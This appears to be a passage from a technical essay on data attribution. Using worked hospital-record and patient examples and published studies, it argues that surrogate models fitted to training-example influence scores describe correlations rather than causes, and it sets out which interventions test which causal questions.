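2. The surrogate predicts a penguin's influence from its bill depth.
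3. So the model relies on these penguins because of their deep bills.

Suppose the scores are accurate and the surrogate has high fidelity, so that both premises are true. The conclusion still doesn't follow.

The scores themselves measure causal effects. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025), which studies how stages of training affect a model, defines the causal effect of a treatment as $\tau=Y(1)-Y(0)$, the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it. Usually only one of these outcomes happens. For example, a patient either takes a drug or doesn't. But researchers can train a model both with and without an example, so leave-one-out influence compares the two outcomes directly, apart from random variation between runs.

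The surrogate compares penguins that have deep bills with other penguins, which may also differ in sex, species or the accuracy of their records. Nobody has changed a bill's depth to see whether the score changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes the interventionist theory of causation, on which C causes E only if some change to C would change E, and only through C. In the encyclopedia's example, men who take birth control pills never become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because the men wouldn't become pregnant without them either.

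"Because of their deep bills" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a deep bill makes a training example influential or that the model uses bill depth to predict sex, and either can be true without the other.

### When a feature only accompanies the cause

Suppose we train a model on records from two hospitals. Hospital A has 900 records, 5% of them mislabeled, and hospital B has 100, 30% of them mislabeled. 10% of A's records and 80% of B's are for patients over 60. Within each hospital, mislabeling is equally common at every age. Let a record's influence be 1 if its label is wrong and 0 otherwise.

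Real scores are never this simple, but mislabelled examples often do have high influence. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observe in *RelatIF* that the examples with the highest influence-function scores are often outliers or mislabelled, which makes them poor explanations of a prediction. Their method ranks each example by its effect on one prediction relative to its effect on the whole model.

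The table gives the expected number of wrong labels, which is why some entries are fractions.

| | Over 60: records | Wrong labels | Average influence | 60 or under: records | Wrong labels | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 4.5 | 0.05 | 810 | 40.5 | 0.05 |
| Hospital B | 80 | 24 | 0.30 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Both | 170 | 28.5 | 0.168 | 830 | 46.5 | 0.056 |

If the data don't record the hospital, a surrogate can only split on age. It correctly predicts an average influence of 0.168 for patients over 60 and 0.056 for the others. Age causes none of this threefold difference, which arises because older patients are more common in the hospital that makes more mistakes.

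The split on age explains only 2.5% of the variance in the scores, but even higher fidelity wouldn't show that age causes the influence. Suppose A treated only younger patients and labeled them all correctly, while B treated only patients over 60 and labeled them all incorrectly. Age would then predict influence perfectly without causing it.

Adding a column for the hospital would improve the surrogate, which would then split on hospital and show no further difference by age. But something about hospital B must cause the errors, such as an old computer system or a staff shortage, so "hospital B" isn't a full explanation either. How far back to trace the cause depends on what one wants to fix.

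### Influential examples and the features a model uses

A feature can also cause a training example to be influential without affecting the model's predictions. Suppose a linear regression predicts how many days patients stay in hospital from a single feature, whether they live in a rural area. Of eight urban patients, four stayed 4 days and four stayed 6. Of two rural patients, one stayed 4 days and the other 6. Both groups average 5 days, so the feature's coefficient is zero and the model predicts 5 days for everyone.

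Removing the rural patient who stayed 6 days lowers the prediction for rural patients from 5 to 4, which changes it by 1 day for two of the ten patients, or 0.2 days averaged over all ten. Removing an urban patient changes the prediction for eight patients by only 0.14 days, or 0.11 on average. Every rural patient scores 0.2 and every urban patient 0.11, so a tree with one split reproduces all the scores. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model uses where patients live to predict their stay.

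Living in a rural area makes these patients influential, because only two patients are rural and each has a leverage of ½. If we change the rural patient who stayed 6 days to an urban one, that patient's score falls to 0.1.

A surrogate can also miss a feature that the model's predictions depend on. Suppose there are six rural and six urban patients. The rural patients stay 3 days longer on average, and in each group, half stay one day longer than the group's average and half stay one day shorter. The model's predictions depend entirely on where patients live, but all twelve patients have the same influence, so the surrogate makes no splits.

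Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, describe how readers might make this mistake with a single influential example. A model classifies a picture of a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation is a training picture of a tiger. A reader might assume that the model has learned to recognise the cat family, or that it treats striped fur as a sign of a carnivore. The explanation fits both, and the model's later predictions will surprise a reader who guesses wrong. Jacovi and colleagues reason about a hypothetical reader and don't test real ones. The risk is probably greater with a surrogate, because a tree that splits on "striped" directly suggests that the model relies on stripes, even when it doesn't.

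To check whether a model uses a feature, one can change the feature in the cases the model is predicting and see whether the predictions change. For the tiger, one could show the model a zebra. This test doesn't require influence scores or retraining.

One can also ask which training examples determine how much a model uses a feature. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024) does this by using an explanation of the model as the influence target. In the example with ten patients, the target could be the coefficient for living in a rural area. Removing the rural patient who stayed 6 days changes this coefficient from 0 to −1, while removing an urban patient who stayed 6 days changes it only to 0.14. A surrogate fitted to these scores would describe the examples that keep the coefficient at zero. Showing what gives those examples their effect would still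 require a separate test.

### How influence depends on the rest of the data

An example's influence can change even when the example itself doesn't. Suppose six more rural patients join the original ten, three with a stay of 4 days and three with a stay of 6. Each group now has eight patients, and all sixteen have a score of 0.07. The original rural patients' score has fallen by almost two thirds, and the rule that rural patients are more influential is no longer true.

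Influence can also rise when the dataset grows. If both of the original rural patients had stayed 6 days, removing one would leave the rural prediction at 6, so neither would have influence. Adding a third rural patient who stayed 3 days would lower the prediction to 5. Removing one of the 6-day patients would then lower it by half a day, to 4.5.

Larger datasets contain such interactions too. In CIFAR-10, *ProxySPEX* (2025) identifies groups of very similar, partly redundant images, and images of different classes that have a greater effect in combination. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the most influential examples tend to resemble one another, so a set of top-scoring examples can be highly redundant. Adding more examples of the kind a surrogate rates highest may therefore help much less than the scores suggest.

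*Data Shapley* (2019) warns that an example's Shapley value, which TMC-Shapley estimates, depends on the other training examples, the learning algorithm and the performance measure. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) adds that changing a single example requires, in principle, recomputing every value.

*A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) reduces this dependence by averaging an example's value over random datasets of a fixed size from the same population. A surrogate fitted to these averages would describe which examples are valuable in a typical dataset. If a fifth of patients live in rural areas, rural patients would be a minority in most of the random datasets, so a rule about them might hold on average. The rule could still fail for larger datasets or a different population.

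Philosophers call a generalisation invariant if it still holds when other things change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that smoking causes lung cancer in people with different diets and environments. The rule about rural patients is much less invariant, because adding six patients broke it. The formula for Cook's distance holds before and after the change, and it explains why the rule failed. The leverage of each rural patient fell from ½ to ⅛ when the group grew from two to eight. A surrogate that used leverage and residuals as inputs would therefore be a better explanation than one that used where patients live, even if both fitted the original scores equally well.

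### What a description is good for

A descriptive surrogate can still be useful, because description can be enough to decide what to do. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, treats causal explanation, prediction and description as different uses of statistical models and warns that people often confuse explanation with prediction.

Suppose someone has time to check 170 of the 1,000 hospital records. A random selection would contain about 13 wrong labels. The records of all patients over 60 would contain about 28, so the rule more than doubles the number of errors found, even though age doesn't cause them. If the hospital were recorded, the checker could instead choose all 100 records from B and 70 from A, which would contain about 33 errors.

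A description can guide data collection in the same way. Chhabra and colleagues used a tree to choose which retina images to label next. The tree only had to identify useful images, whether or not the features in its splits made them useful.

The rule misleads people who use it to decide what to change. If both hospitals told their staff to label patients over 60 more carefully, hospital A would direct that extra care to patients whose records contain no more errors than anyone else's. Excluding older patients from future data would also be a mistake, because the model would lose many correct records and probably predict less accurately for older people. The rule also might not work in a third hospital that has many older patients but hardly any errors.

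### Which test answers which question

Finding out why examples are influential requires changing the data, or at least comparing examples that are otherwise alike. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) makes this point about language models. Earlier studies had found that patterns in the training data correlate with the development of particular circuits, but the paper calls most of this evidence observational and changes the data instead.

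The right intervention depends on the question.

| Question | Test | Result in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model depend on this group? | Remove the group and retrain, then do the same with equally many random records | Removing patients over 60 takes out 28.5 wrong labels, compared with 12.75 |
| Do wrong labels make the group influential? | Correct the labels, retrain and recompute the scores | Every score falls to 0 |
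| Does the feature itself make the group influential? | Change only the feature, retrain and recompute the scores | No score changes |
| Does another recorded feature account for the difference? | Compare examples with and without the feature within each hospital | The difference disappears |

If removing the group has a larger effect than removing random examples, the model depends on the group, but this doesn't show why. Removing patients over 60 has a larger effect even though their age is irrelevant. If removing the group doesn't have a larger effect, either the scores are wrong or other examples, such as duplicates, make up for the missing ones.

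Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *From Behavior to Provenance* on a small model that learns to make predictions from tables. They trained it on 5,000 synthetic tasks and used influence functions to estimate how much each task contributed to its performance on 22 real datasets. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest estimated contributions lowered the area by 0.013. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across only four removals. Removing the 5% with the lowest estimated contributions raised it by 0.003.

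Because the tasks were synthetic, Bouadi and colleagues also knew how each one had been made. Some contained a shortcut, a misleading correlation that a model could learn in place of the real pattern. When they measured influence on the model's performance on data with shortcuts, tasks containing a shortcut were 1.60 times as common in the top 5% by influence functions as in the whole set, and 1.81 times as common in the top 5% by TracIn. Yet removing TracIn's top shortcut tasks had a smaller effect than removing those chosen by influence functions. A surrogate with "contains a shortcut" as an input could therefore show a clearer pattern in TracIn's scores, even though they were the worse guide to what the model depends on.

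Researchers can give such results names that imply more than removal shows. Pradhan and colleagues call a set of training examples a "root cause" of bias if removing it narrows the fairness gap without reversing it. By this definition, even a random set counts if its removal happens to narrow the gap slightly. If the target were the number of wrong labels instead of the gap, patients over 60 would count as a root cause of the hospitals' errors.

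If correcting a group's labels lowers its influence scores, the label errors were responsible. If the group remains influential, its features are probably the cause, for example because the group is rare. This test needs someone who can find the correct labels, but unlike removing examples, it doesn't shrink the group.

Changing the content of a training example can have a very different effect from changing its weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared the two in four language models. The target behaviour was abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then retrained each model after deleting them, doubling their weight or rewriting their answers.

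Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted. Rewriting the answers as refusals made the models abstain more often, and rewriting them to encourage answering made the models abstain less. Both effects were substantially larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote randomly chosen examples.

The scores were useful for choosing which training examples to change, even though they poorly predicted the effect of giving the original examples more or less weight. The experiment gives little evidence that the original answers had shaped the models' abstention, because the rewritten answers added new information. Correcting a wrong label also adds new information, so its effect needn't match the effect of deleting the example. To learn what the errors did, it helps to test both correction and deletion.

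Changing only the feature comes closest to the interventionist definition of a cause. If changing only an example's age or address changes its influence, that feature contributes to the influence. If the influence stays the same, the feature was probably just correlated with something else that does contribute.

The updates that Pradhan and colleagues suggest are tests of this kind, but some change several features at once. For the older women in the credit data, the update changed both age and gender, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. A more informative test on the income data changed the marital status of divorced, separated or widowed people aged 45 or over to married, but kept their age range the same. This narrowed the gap by 13.8%, while removing these people narrowed it by 13.3%. Marital status therefore seems to matter to this group's effect on the gap.

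Even this result needs some caution, because the system had searched for the update that would narrow the gap most. Changing one column can also produce impossible records. The income data have a separate column for family relationships, so changing only marital status might make a person married but neither a husband nor a wife. A model trained on such records could change because of the contradiction. But changing every related column too would no longer test marital status alone.

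**Comparing within strata** means comparing the age groups within sets of examples that share some other feature, such as the hospital. Of the four tests, this one takes the least compute because it can use the existing scores, with no new training. If the difference between age groups disappears within each hospital, the hospital accounts for it. If it remains, the hospital doesn't fully account for it, but a feature that nobody recorded still might.

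Strata can also be too small to give a clear answer. Hospital B has only 20 patients aged 60 or under, so the difference in error rates between its two age groups has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A real difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. If B treated only patients over 60, there would be no younger patients to compare them with.

Dividing the data by the wrong feature can hide a real cause. Suppose older patients have longer medical histories, and staff make more mistakes with long histories. Among patients with histories of the same length, age would make no difference to the error rate, but it would still be one cause of the errors because it leads to longer histories.

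Bouadi and colleagues combined strata with removal. Their synthetic tasks often have several properties at once, so shortcuts could be common among the top tasks without being the cause. They therefore looked only at tasks with shortcuts and removed either those with the highest scores or the same number at random. Performance on data with shortcuts fell by 0.043 when they removed the highest-scoring tasks and by 0.016 when they removed random ones. Since every removed task contained a shortcut, having one can't account for the difference. The scores must have reflected something else that makes some of these tasks matter more, and a surrogate whose only input was the presence of a shortcut would miss it.
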